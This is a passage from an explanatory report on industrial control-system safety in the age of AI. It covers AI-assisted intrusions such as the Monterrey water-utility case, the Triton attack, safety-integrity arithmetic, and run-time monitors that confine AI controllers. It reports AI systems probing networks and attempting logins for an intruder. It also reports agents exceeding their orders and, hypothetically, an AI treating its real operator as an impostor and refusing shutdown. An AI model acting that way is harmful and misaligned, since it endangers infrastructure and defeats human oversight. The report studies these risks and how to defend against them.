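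Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. It has carried out more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems, according to its *OT Cybersecurity for Business*. In September 2026 it also promoted a report on AI attackers together with Guile, a product for countering them. Booz Allen chose the objectives and built the factory, and no one has independently repeated the tests. It calls the findings preliminary and says the effect on a real plant would depend on the plant's design and mechanical safeguards.

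None of this makes the results wrong, because it is easy to see whether a robotic arm has moved, and the firm also reported the defences that worked. More caution is needed about the claim that the models did in one run what used to take several specialists days of work. This appears to be an estimate, and timing a team of people on the same network would be a much better test.

### The intrusion in Monterrey

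In the winter of 2025–26, an unidentified intruder broke into 11 Mexican government organisations and a municipal water utility, according to *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* by Dragos, an American industrial security company. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the utility serves the Monterrey area and that the intruder used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

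After getting into the utility's office network in January 2026, the intruder asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial equipment, identified its function and classified it as a valuable target. The intruder had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems and had shown no real knowledge of them. Claude then tried to log in to the server with lists of likely passwords it had compiled, but failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had reached the control systems.

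The case supports part of what Booz Allen found. Within hours of reaching the office network, Claude had supplied the industrial knowledge the intruder lacked. Dragos thinks this would normally take much longer. But the methods were already public, and a password was enough to keep the intruder out of the control systems.

Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that some intrusions in the wider campaign still involved manual hacking. A person had directed Claude against these networks, so it had not gone outside its orders to break in, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

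Dragos argues that preventive measures are no longer enough and that plants must monitor their industrial networks, and it sells products for doing so. Its view of AI is nonetheless restrained. It writes that some public discussion has amplified fear, that it has not seen attackers use AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that current models offer no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. This judgement deserves some weight because Dragos profits from alarm and so has little reason to understate the danger. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the American water sector's information-sharing body, passed on the main findings on 7 May, the day after Dragos reported them.

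### Real damage without a known AI role

Attacks that did physical damage in 2026 have not been publicly linked to AI. Help Net Security reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over about six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes. Attackers also put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Help Net Security names neither the plant nor the utilities, so it is hard to judge how much control the operators lost or how they recovered it.

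Hackers manipulated refrigeration systems in French supermarkets to spoil food and start fires, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Cybersecurity Help cites Poland's domestic intelligence agency, which described intrusions at water treatment plants in several small towns in 2025. Some of the intruders gained access to the industrial controls.

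The lack of a public attribution is only weak evidence that the attackers did not use AI, because a command that an AI model helped to prepare can be identical to any other command sent to a PLC. The AI's part in the Mexican intrusion is known because researchers at another company, Gambit Security, recovered a large collection of the intruder's material, which investigators seldom get. But intruders were disrupting power and water long before these models existed, and a small waterworks that uses a default password is in danger even from intruders without AI.

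### Time and expertise

For years, obscurity gave industrial systems some protection. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, Cary and Cebul (2020) observed that the systems' unusual structure and proprietary protocols made them difficult targets, and expected machine learning to change this. AI has since weakened that protection. Attackers like the intruder in Monterrey, who can get into an office network but would not recognise a SCADA server, probably gain most. Crude attacks on badly protected sites were already easy without AI, and the most capable states already had specialists in industrial systems.

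Other tests had similar results and limits. Jones (2026) reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against PLCs of a kind that water utilities use. Yeni Şafak reports that the security company Frenos tested ten models, and that the best three produced workable attack plans in about 90 per cent of attempts. The best model that anyone could download and run did so in 36 per cent. But the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that they did not have, which would make a plan fail in a real plant. Frenos said that its study did not show that AI can find targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

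The time AI saves intruders depends heavily on the defences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested AI models on a hardened imitation of a company's office network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, but took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. No human defenders were watching, the models' safeguards were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The setting differed too much from Booz Allen's for an exact comparison, but the difference between 16 minutes and 15 hours suggests that hardening a network well beyond basic precautions can give defenders who are monitoring the network many more hours to respond.

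That margin may not last. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had needed a median of 42.6 hours, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

No public case shows an AI model taking control of machinery in a working plant, with or without human help. The laboratory tests come closer, but moving a robotic arm is much easier than what Stuxnet did. Stuxnet's makers had to know how centrifuges fail, and to damage them slowly enough that the staff kept looking for ordinary faults. Nobody has shown that a model can plan that kind of damage and hide it from operators who are watching the real process.

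Anthropic argues that better models can help defenders as well as attackers. Defenders of industrial systems may benefit later, because an office computer can be updated overnight, while a PLC that runs a furnace or a pipeline may have to wait months for the next maintenance shutdown.

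## Shutdown systems that do not depend on the controller

If a controller freezes, has a programming error or is executing an intruder's commands, the operator needs a way to stop the machine without going through the controller. Many household appliances have one. *Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems*, a page from an instrumentation textbook, gives the example of a switch that cuts off a clothes dryer's energy source when the dryer gets too hot. The switch works regardless of what the dryer's program is doing, and would work just as well if the program were an AI.

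In a refinery, a safety system like the one on the town's water tank does this job. The system is idle nearly all the time, so a shutdown valve that has rusted open looks just like one that works, and the owner may not learn of the fault until an emergency.

### Layers of protection

*Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* (2013), a guide published by the trade magazine *Control* and sponsored by the equipment maker ABB, describes a plant's defences as a series of layers. The first is the design of the process itself, such as a vessel that can withstand a higher pressure. The next three are the ordinary controller, an operator who responds to alarms, and the safety system, which shuts the process down automatically. If all of these fail, a relief valve can release the pressure, a dike can contain a spill, and emergency crews can respond.

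Engineers estimate the combined effect of several safeguards by multiplication, a method known as layers-of-protection analysis. In an invented example, a controller lets the pressure in a vessel rise too far once in 10 years. The operator misses the alarm one time in 10, the safety system fails one time in 200, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. The vessel should then burst about once in 10 × 10 × 200 × 100 = 2 million years.

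The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the controller, the alarm and the safety system all read the same pressure sensor, which sticks at a normal reading once in 50 years. When it sticks, the controller lets the pressure rise, no alarm sounds and the safety system does nothing. Only the relief valve is left, so the vessel bursts about once in 5,000 years, 400 times as often as in the first calculation.

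Engineers disagree about how much the control and safety systems may share. According to Control, some want complete physical separation, preferably with equipment from different suppliers, while others think separation in software can reduce risk just as well. The international standards allow shared hardware if failures and maintenance of the control system cannot compromise safety. The guide notes that suppliers tend to favour the arrangement they sell.

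### Fail-safe design

A *fail-safe* device moves to its safe position when it loses power. In a typical shutdown valve on a fuel line, a spring pushes the valve closed and compressed air holds it open. If the air hose bursts or the electrical signal that keeps the air on is lost, the spring closes the valve. Designers usually reverse the arrangement for cooling water, so that a loss of air or signal opens the valve.

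A well-designed emergency stop works in a similar way. A small current through the button's contacts keeps the motor's power switch, called a contactor, closed. Pressing the button cuts the current and stops the motor, and so does a broken wire. The deadman on Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, by contrast, needed battery power to act, so a flat battery could disable it.

Fail-safe design makes dangerous failures rarer but cannot eliminate them, because springs break and contacts weld together. In a worked example of a mine's stop circuit, Sammarco assumes that 5 per cent of stop-switch failures and 10 per cent of contactor failures are dangerous, meaning they prevent a stop.

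The drawback of this design is unwanted stops. Sammarco's switch and contactor each fail five times in a million hours. If every failure that isn't dangerous stops the pump, the two together cause an unwanted stop about once in 12 years. A mine with 100 such circuits would have about eight a year, and each stop would give the staff a reason to bypass the circuit.

### Hard-wired stops and watchdog timers

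A *hard-wired* stop has no program between the button and the contactor. An electrician can trace the whole path with a meter, and no software update can change it. The longwall's emergency stop did depend on software, and a firmware change introduced its 100-microsecond gap.

A hard-wired button works only if someone presses it. A *watchdog timer* acts automatically, but only when a computer stops running its program. The timer counts down from, say, half a second. Each time the program completes a cycle, it sends a pulse that restarts the count. If the program hangs, the pulses stop, the count reaches zero, and the timer resets the computer or cuts off its outputs.

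Resetting a frozen computer may not be enough. If the computer has left a thruster valve open, as may have happened on Clementine, the thruster keeps firing during the restart unless the timer also closes the valve. The restarted program must then begin with its outputs off and its old commands erased. On one of the longwalls MSHA inspected in 1991, a restarted computer carried out a command from before the stoppage.

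If a separate routine sends the pulse, the pulses may continue after the important part of the program has stopped. Remote Agent failed this way on Deep Space 1, when one part got stuck while others kept running. A better program sends the pulse only after every essential task has reported that it finished. Even then, the timer detects only a missing pulse. If a stuck level sensor caused the water tank to overflow, the PLC would still send its pulses on time.

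### The standards and their four levels

Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of safety systems from relays, which are electrically operated switches, wired together. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026) explains that many opposed replacing relays with programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Relays were easier to understand and check. A software fault could stay hidden until particular conditions triggered it, and anyone who changed a program might introduce a new one. But PLCs could report their own faults, record how quickly a safety function responded and handle plants too complex for relays.

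The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 61508 in 1998 as a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It covers these systems from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning. Manufacturers use it to design and certify equipment. IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants and is mainly for the companies that assemble and run the safety systems there.

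The standards set two kinds of requirement, as Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, explains. One states what the safety system must do, such as closing a valve within five seconds when the pressure passes 40 bar. The other concerns the probability that it will do so. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that the function does not work when needed, and the safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade based on it. Lundteigen gives the limits for each level:

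| SIL | PFD, if needed less than once a year | Meaning | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Fails once in 10 to 100 demands | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Fails once in 100 to 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Fails once in 1,000 to 10,000 demands | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Fails once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

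A function with a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³ fails about once in 200 demands, so if the plant needs it once a year, it will fail to prevent an accident about once in 200 years. Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it. The framework for American mines that Sammarco describes uses only SIL 1 to 3. It assigns SIL 3 to a catastrophic hazard that is likely to arise occasionally, and SIL 2 to one with only a remote chance of arising.

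A higher SIL also brings stricter requirements for design, software and working procedures. A system with a low calculated PFD does not qualify for SIL 3 unless it meets these requirements too.

### Sammarco's stop circuit

Sammarco's example has a stop switch, a programmable logic controller (PLC) and a contactor in series. Pressing the switch signals the PLC to open the contactor, which stops a hydraulic pump. If any of the three fails dangerously, the pump keeps running, so the circuit's probability of failure on demand is the sum of theirs. The mine tests the circuit once a week.

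For the switch and the contactor, the calculation is

PFD = ½ × dangerous failure rate × test interval

The formula includes a factor of one half because a part that breaks at a random moment between two tests has, on average, been broken for half the interval by the next test. The formula also assumes that repairs take almost no time.

| Part | Dangerous failures per hour | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Stop switch | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
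| Contactor | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PLC | Not stated | 4.5 × 10⁻³, from its manufacturer |
| Whole circuit | | 4.56 × 10⁻³ |

The circuit fails about once in 219 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. The paper misprints the switch's rate as 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ and therefore gives a slightly lower total of 4.54 × 10⁻³, which is also in SIL 2.

The PLC accounts for almost 99 per cent of the circuit's PFD. Testing the switch and the contactor every day instead of every week would reduce the PFD by only about 1 per cent. Without the PLC, the other two parts would fail about once in 16,000 demands. This seems a strong argument for wiring the switch straight to the contactor, but it depends on one manufacturer's figure for one PLC.

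In *Programmable Electronic and Hardwired Emergency Shutdown Systems*, Sammarco (2007) later compared a PLC-based shutdown system with a hard-wired one. Sammarco found that both could reach SIL 3, counting only random hardware failures, and that the PLC-based system was much simpler to design and validate. So a PLC need not be the weak part of a stop circuit if engineers choose and arrange it for the purpose.

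Whether activation was automatic or manual made the larger difference. Neither system could reach SIL 3 if a person had to press the button, because people are far more likely to fail than the hardware. The study's abstract is inconsistent about the level a manual stop can reach, saying in one place that it does not meet SIL 1 and in another that it can reach SIL 1 but no higher.

If a miner fails to press the button in time in one emergency in 10, a stop with the earlier circuit fails in about 10.4 per cent of emergencies. Hardware ten times as reliable would reduce this only to about 10.0 per cent. Adding a separate automatic trip that works 99 times in 100 would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent, if the trip fails independently of the manual stop.

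An automatic trip needs a measurable sign of danger. In a filling tank, that sign is the water level. But a shield about to crush a miner may be moving exactly as it does in normal work, so the trip would have to detect the miner.

The SIL 2 rating also assumes that miners need the stop less than once a year. If they need it more often, the rating under the standards depends on the circuit's dangerous failures per hour. The switch and contactor together have a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is also in SIL 2, but Sammarco gives no hourly rate for the PLC.

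### Why a second channel disappoints

The obvious way to improve a stop circuit is to add a second one, so that either can stop the machine. Suppose each channel is a switch and a contactor with a combined dangerous failure rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, and the owner tests them once a year, or every 8,760 hours. One channel has a PFD of

½ × 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 = 3.3 × 10⁻³

If two channels fail independently, and the owner tests both at the same time, their PFD is

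⅓ × (7.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760)² = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

This is slightly higher than the square of one channel's PFD, because both channels are most likely to be broken late in the year. Even so, the second channel appears to make the stop about 230 times less likely to fail.

Real channels share causes of failure. Damp can get into both enclosures, or a technician can make the same wiring mistake twice, and both contactors may come from the same bad batch. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, and IEC (2010) devotes an annex of the current IEC 61508 to calculating its effect on hardware. A simple method assumes that a fixed share of dangerous failures disables every channel at once. If that share is 10 per cent, the two parts of the PFD are:

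- *Both channels fail together:* ½ × 0.1 × 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁴
- *The channels fail separately:* ⅓ × (0.9 × 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760)² = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵

The total is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the second channel makes the stop only about 10 times as reliable. A third channel would lower the total by about 3 per cent, whereas reducing the shared failures from 10 to 5 per cent would nearly halve it. Designers may therefore choose two different kinds of sensor, or buy from two manufacturers, instead of adding more copies.

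Letting either channel stop the machine also roughly doubles the number of unwanted stops. A common compromise is to install three channels and stop the machine when at least two of them signal a stop. One faulty channel can then neither cause a stop nor prevent one. With the same failure rates and 10 per cent of failures shared by all three, the PFD is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, slightly higher than with two channels.

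Tests can also miss faults. A contactor that opens easily with the pump idle, for instance, may still weld shut when it has to interrupt the full current. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a workshop presentation from the 61508 Association, covers imperfect testing and common-cause failure. If the yearly test of a single channel finds 90 per cent of dangerous faults and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every 10 years, the PFD rises from 3.3 × 10⁻³ to about 6.2 × 10⁻³. More than half of the new figure comes from the faults that the test misses, although they make up only a tenth of dangerous faults.

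### The Triton attack

In 2017 a cyberattack on a Saudi petrochemical plant showed how a single cause could affect both a plant's controls and its safety system. Intruders reached the plant's safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, and installed malicious software now known as Triton. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) describes the target as a refinery and says that nobody had confidently identified the company. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) names it as Petro Rabigh, a large complex on the Red Sea.

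On 2 June one safety controller tripped and halted the refinery. Specialists from Schneider Electric tested the controller on site and in a laboratory but found nothing very unusual, according to E&E News. They blamed a mechanical fault. The refinery restarted after seven days, while the intruders were still in its networks.

At 7.43 p.m. on 4 August, six safety controllers started a shutdown. The engineers on duty saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. This time the refinery stayed down for 10 days, and investigators found Triton. Nobody was hurt, and the attack did no physical damage.

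Each controller contained redundant processors that were supposed to run the same program, and the controllers stopped the plant when a comparison between those processors failed, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, which cited the security firm FireEye's analysis. An indictment of one accused intruder, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that the intruders designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while everything looked normal, but that it instead caused a fault that led to both shutdowns.

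Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* says that the safety system behaved as it was supposed to. Its self-checking did work, detecting an anomaly and taking the plant to a safe state. But the shutdown does not show that the altered controllers would have acted in a real emergency, because there was no dangerous pressure or temperature that evening. Sources told E&E News that the intruders probably did not mean to trigger the shutdown. A version of Triton without the fault might have stayed in the controllers until an emergency occurred.

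The intruders had also broken into the plant's control system, so they could have created a dangerous condition and disabled the automatic response to it. A calculation that treated the two systems as independent would have been badly wrong, and a 10 per cent allowance for common causes would not have covered an intruder who could alter six controllers in the same way.

Jeffries and colleagues say that the owner had not properly separated the safety network from the other networks. The intruders could overwrite only controllers that someone had left in "program" mode, a setting meant for legitimate changes. Jeffries and colleagues recommend leaving that mode off during normal operation and sounding an alarm whenever a controller enters it.

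They also recommend layers that an intruder cannot reprogram, such as safety logic built from relays, pressure relief valves and dikes. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, so no network command can keep it shut. This is a good reason to keep mechanical protection even in a plant whose programmable safety system has a very low probability of failure on demand (PFD).

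Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. This is surprisingly low for a company with annual sales of more than $9 billion, or about $1 million an hour, according to E&E News, so the figure may cover only a small part of the loss. The June shutdown is the more useful warning for other plants. The attack tripped the safety system two months before anyone recognized it, but the unexplained trip looked like the ordinary faults that a fail-safe system often produces.

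### Errors that the figures leave out

A PFD covers random hardware faults, such as a worn switch or a burnt-out circuit. Lundteigen notes that a PFD does not account for every type of failure and depends on uncertain data and on assumptions about testing. The figure excludes mistakes in the program or specification, which have no failure rate in the ordinary sense because they produce the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise.

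Sammarco repeats an example from a longwall mine. A programmer changed the software that moved the shields and accidentally deleted the code that rejected implausible reports of the shearer's position. When a fault in the shearer later produced a false position, a shield moved unexpectedly. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) calculated from the hardware alone would not have changed when the code was deleted.

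Another of Sammarco's examples combines details from several real accidents. A loose connection in a remote control makes a mining machine move suddenly, and a maintenance worker breaks an arm getting out of the way. The manufacturer had left out the part of the software that would have detected the fault, in a rush to add a function that the customer wanted by the next day.

IEC 61508 tries to prevent such errors by requiring written specifications, reviews, tests and checks by competent people, all of which become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. These measures probably prevent many errors, but nobody can count the ones that remain. They also cannot guarantee that the specification is right. If a vessel bursts at 35 bar, a safety system specified to close a valve at 40 bar will not protect it, however reliably the system works.

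### Machines with no safe state to stop in

Everything so far assumes that the machine is safe once it has stopped. An aircraft in flight needs its control functions to keep working. For functions like these, the standards use dangerous failures per hour, the last column of the SIL table, instead of the chance of failing on a single demand. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 3 million hours a year. At 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit of SIL 1, the fleet would have 30 a year. At 10⁻⁸, the upper limit of SIL 4, it would have one in about 33 years. Aviation has its own standards, but the calculation shows why they have to be so strict.

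In an underground coal mine, stopping the shearer usually makes the miners safer, but stopping the ventilation fans lets methane build up. If methane seeps into 2,000 cubic metres of tunnel at 0.1 cubic metres a second with the fans off, it reaches 5 per cent of the air, the lowest concentration that can explode, in about 17 minutes. The stop button for the machines therefore must not stop the fans. If a fan fails, a sensible response is to cut the power to the machines at the coal face and get everyone out. The workers are safe only once they have left, which takes time and needs clear escape routes.

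On a power grid, generators that disconnect to avoid damage make a shortage worse, which is why the Texas operators cut off customers in 2021. Under-frequency relays can automatically disconnect blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls too low, so that the rest of the grid keeps running.

A machine that cannot stop immediately needs a simpler backup system that can take over and keep it going until it can stop safely. The longer the backup must run, the more reliable it has to be. A backup flight control system that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing during the two hours it may take to reach an airport. A hospital generator with the same failure rate has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of failing if it has to run for three days.

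## Limits on what an AI controller may do, and the rules that require them

A simple backup that takes over from a complicated controller is also a common way to limit an AI. To design one, engineers must know which of the AI's commands would be dangerous. They can't learn this from the failure rates of switches and valves, because an AI can give a harmful command while every part works.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

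In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Its software held back the braking systems until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, which required a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down on one side first and its wheels slid on the water, so the wheel brakes came on 4 seconds late and the reverse thrust 9 seconds late, when the aircraft had used more than half the runway. Two people died. The software had operated exactly as designed (Thomas, 2018). Airbus later lowered the load threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons.

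System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards in advance. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, explains that it looks for broken parts and also for unsafe interactions between parts that all work. Slides by Thomas (2019) set out four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands what, and what information comes back.
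3. Find the commands that could be unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might give them, or why a good command might not take effect.

The fourth step often leads to the *process model*, the controller's model of what it is controlling. According to Thomas (2013), accidents often occur when that model is wrong. At Warsaw, the software's model showed the aircraft as still in the air.

### Four questions about a valve

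Suppose an AI adjusts a *choke*, the valve that sets how fast oil and gas leave a well. The AI was rewarded for production during training. The well feeds a pipeline that can withstand 100 bar, so any higher pressure is dangerous. Analysts using STPA ask four questions about each command the AI can give.

| Question | Unsafe behaviour at the well | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is a necessary command missing? | Someone shuts a valve downstream, the pressure climbs, and the AI leaves the choke open | The training never included a blocked pipeline |
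| Is a command wrong? | The AI opens the choke further at 98 bar | The pressure sensor reads 90 |
| Does it come too early, too late or out of order? | After a shutdown, the AI opens the choke before the downstream valve has opened | Its information about that valve is 30 seconds old |
| Does it stop too soon or last too long? | The AI begins to close the choke and stops halfway | The pressure dipped for a moment |

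Closing the choke can also be the wrong command, because wax can block the pipeline if the oil stands still and cools. A rule that closes the choke at the slightest doubt therefore increases the risk of a blockage.

The answers become rules that a PLC can enforce, such as keeping the choke shut until the downstream valve is confirmed open. This ordinary interlock works regardless of how the AI reached its decision.

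The drawing from the second step can reveal a hazard that nobody would see by examining any single valve. Suppose two wells, each with its own AI, feed the same pipeline, which is at 94 bar. Each AI calculates that opening its choke will raise the pressure by 4 bar, to 98. Both open, and the pressure rises to 102 bar, even though no part failed and each decision was sound given the information available.

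Kim adds, in slides on STPA for subsea equipment, that the analysis can start while a design is still a concept, when changes are cheap. A conventional study of component failures has to wait for the detailed design. STPA cannot provide probabilities, so it might show that the two AIs can overfill the pipeline, but not how often to expect it.

### STPA applied to loss of control of AI

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied the method to the people supervising an AI. In their model, the controller is a human, such as an employee of the company that runs the AI, and the AI is part of what that person controls. The human gives the commands, including the one to switch the AI off.

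They think bad timing and wrong duration could be the hardest problems, because an AI may act much faster than its supervisor. A supervisor who can't react in time has to predict what the AI will do, and will probably predict badly. Their example of wrong duration is a supervisor who takes a faulty AI out of service and then puts it back, wrongly believing it is safe.

Several of the reasons given for a missing stop command have little to do with the AI's design. The company may never have set adequate limits, may depend on the AI too heavily to take it offline, or may relax its limits after avoiding incidents only by luck. Other reasons involve a false process model, as when staff underestimate what the AI can do or fail to notice that conditions no longer match those it was trained on.

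The AI may also refuse to comply. Their list includes an AI that tampers with the check on who is giving orders and treats the real operator as an impostor. It also includes an AI that refuses because it correctly sees that obeying would breach a safety limit. The two refusals could look the same to the operator, which is a good reason to keep a way of stopping the AI that doesn't depend on the AI itself.

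The researchers reasoned out these possibilities and did not estimate how often any of them happens. Their one worked case is a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI scans chats for bomb threats. Barrett and colleagues also left out automated AI controllers, so their analysis does not cover the AI at the well unless one treats it as part of the process that the operator controls. They did not compare STPA with other methods. By their account, Mylius had already applied it to an AI coding agent in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) and found causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This is some evidence that STPA produces a longer list of hazards, but nobody seems to have tested whether companies that use it have fewer accidents with AI.

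### A monitor that takes over at 96 bar

A run-time monitor can enforce the rules that such an analysis produces. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the classic arrangement, called Simplex. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe runs the machine, a simple safe controller stands by, and the monitor decides which of the two is in charge. Engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, and later used it with learned ones.

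The safe controller does not have to do the AI's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental. The AI at the well might weigh production against wear on a dozen pieces of equipment, while the safe controller only has to close the choke and is therefore simple enough to verify.

The monitor needs to know when to switch. Suppose the pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar a second, and that detecting the danger and closing the choke takes 8 seconds in all. The pressure can then rise by another 0.5 × 8 = 4 bar after it reaches the switching point, so

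switching point = 100 − (0.5 × 8) = 96 bar

The safe controller has to take over at 96 bar or below. This limit is slightly pessimistic because it assumes the pressure climbs at full speed until the choke is shut, although the flow falls as the choke closes.

The monitor has to assume the fastest possible rise in pressure, rather than the current one, because the AI's next action could speed it up. At 99 bar and a rise of 0.1 bar a second, the pressure would reach only 99.8 bar in 8 seconds, which would seem to let the AI stay in charge. But if the AI fully opened the choke one second later, the rise would jump to 0.5 bar a second and the pressure would reach 103.1 bar before anything could stop it. Newer designs continually calculate every state the plant could reach in the time available, so they can leave the AI in charge for longer when it could do little harm.

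Designers can also shrink that room by having a PLC limit how quickly the AI may open the choke. If the pressure then can't rise faster than 0.25 bar a second, the switching point moves up to 98 bar. This helps only if the AI's own movements cause the fastest rise, because the limit wouldn't slow the rise from a blocked pipeline.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI regained control as soon as the pressure fell below 96 bar, it could immediately raise the pressure again, and the choke would keep opening and closing. The monitor might instead wait until the pressure falls to 90 bar and an operator consents. InnoCube's Safety Cage likewise keeps the learned controller off until an operator resets it.

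Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, an AI under a monitor can be stopped whether or not it has a reason to allow it, as long as it cannot change the monitor's limit or the program that closes the choke.

### When the assumptions are wrong

The figure of 96 bar is only as good as the numbers behind it.

| What is wrong | True pressure when the monitor acts | Highest pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 bar | 100 bar |
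| The pressure rises at 0.8 bar a second | 96 bar | 102.4 bar |
| A worn choke stretches the 8 seconds to 12 | 96 bar | 102 bar |
| The sensor reads 3 bar too low | 99 bar | 103 bar |
| The sensor reads 3 bar low and the pressure rises at 0.8 | 99 bar | 105.4 bar |
| The sensor sticks at 90 | The monitor never acts | Whatever the well can deliver |

At 0.8 bar a second, the pressure passes 100 bar after 5 seconds, while the choke is still closing, even though the monitor and the safe controller would both have worked as designed. A mathematical proof that a monitor keeps a plant safe applies to a model of the plant, so it does not guarantee safety if the real pipeline fills faster than the modelled one.

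Allowing for both the faster rise and the sensor error would put the switching point at 100 − 6.4 − 3 = 90.6 bar. The AI could then never use the range from 90.6 to 96 bar, which may provide some of its benefit, so the owner has a reason to reduce the margin.

The sensor errors matter most if the AI and the monitor share a sensor. A reading that is 3 bar low can then lead the AI to raise the pressure and also delay the monitor's response. Separate sensors prevent one faulty sensor from affecting both, and a relief valve still protects the pipeline if both sensors are wrong.

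Another weakness of Simplex is that engineers can let the AI operate only where they have proved that the safe controller can recover, and this region may be smaller than the truly safe one. *Safety filters*, which adjust the AI's commands instead of replacing the AI, are an alternative, but they can make the controls jitter. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to enlarge the provable region by keeping several safe controllers ready and choosing between them as conditions change. The paper reports that the system, built for path-following mobile robots, stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults and protected a robot whose controller had learned by imitation.

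### Flight tests on a modified F-16

In the best recent trial, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to fit a monitor called Guardrails to an F-16 modified for research (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). Guardrails blends in its corrections gradually, whereas Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s away from the ground, takes over completely at the last moment.

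It continually simulates a recovery manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's present position and speed. The manoeuvre has to stay within every limit on the way and end in a condition already known to be safe. As the margin shrinks, a number called λ rises from 0 to 1, and the aircraft receives roughly

command = (1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the recovery command

For instance, if the pilot pulls 4 g just below an altitude ceiling and the recovery calls for 1 g, the aircraft pulls 2.5 g at λ = 0.5. Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot notices no difference.

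Over five flights, a pilot flew 14 test scenarios with limits on g-force and altitude and a virtual fence around the permitted airspace. The pilot sometimes deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft within every limit in all 14 scenarios. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first time a monitor based on this mathematics had flown on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft.

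Fourteen successes are weak evidence by themselves, because a system that failed in 19 per cent of such tests would still pass 14 in a row about one time in 20. Most of the confidence has to come from the mathematics, which depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model. The commands also came from a human pilot, so the flights did not test whether the monitor would treat an AI's commands in the same way. It should, because a monitor of this kind doesn't depend on who gives the commands, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for an AI.

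InnoCube's Safety Cage monitored a learned controller in orbit, but it is hard to find published trials of such a monitor at a well, mine or factory with results that outsiders could check.

### What the safety standards say about AI

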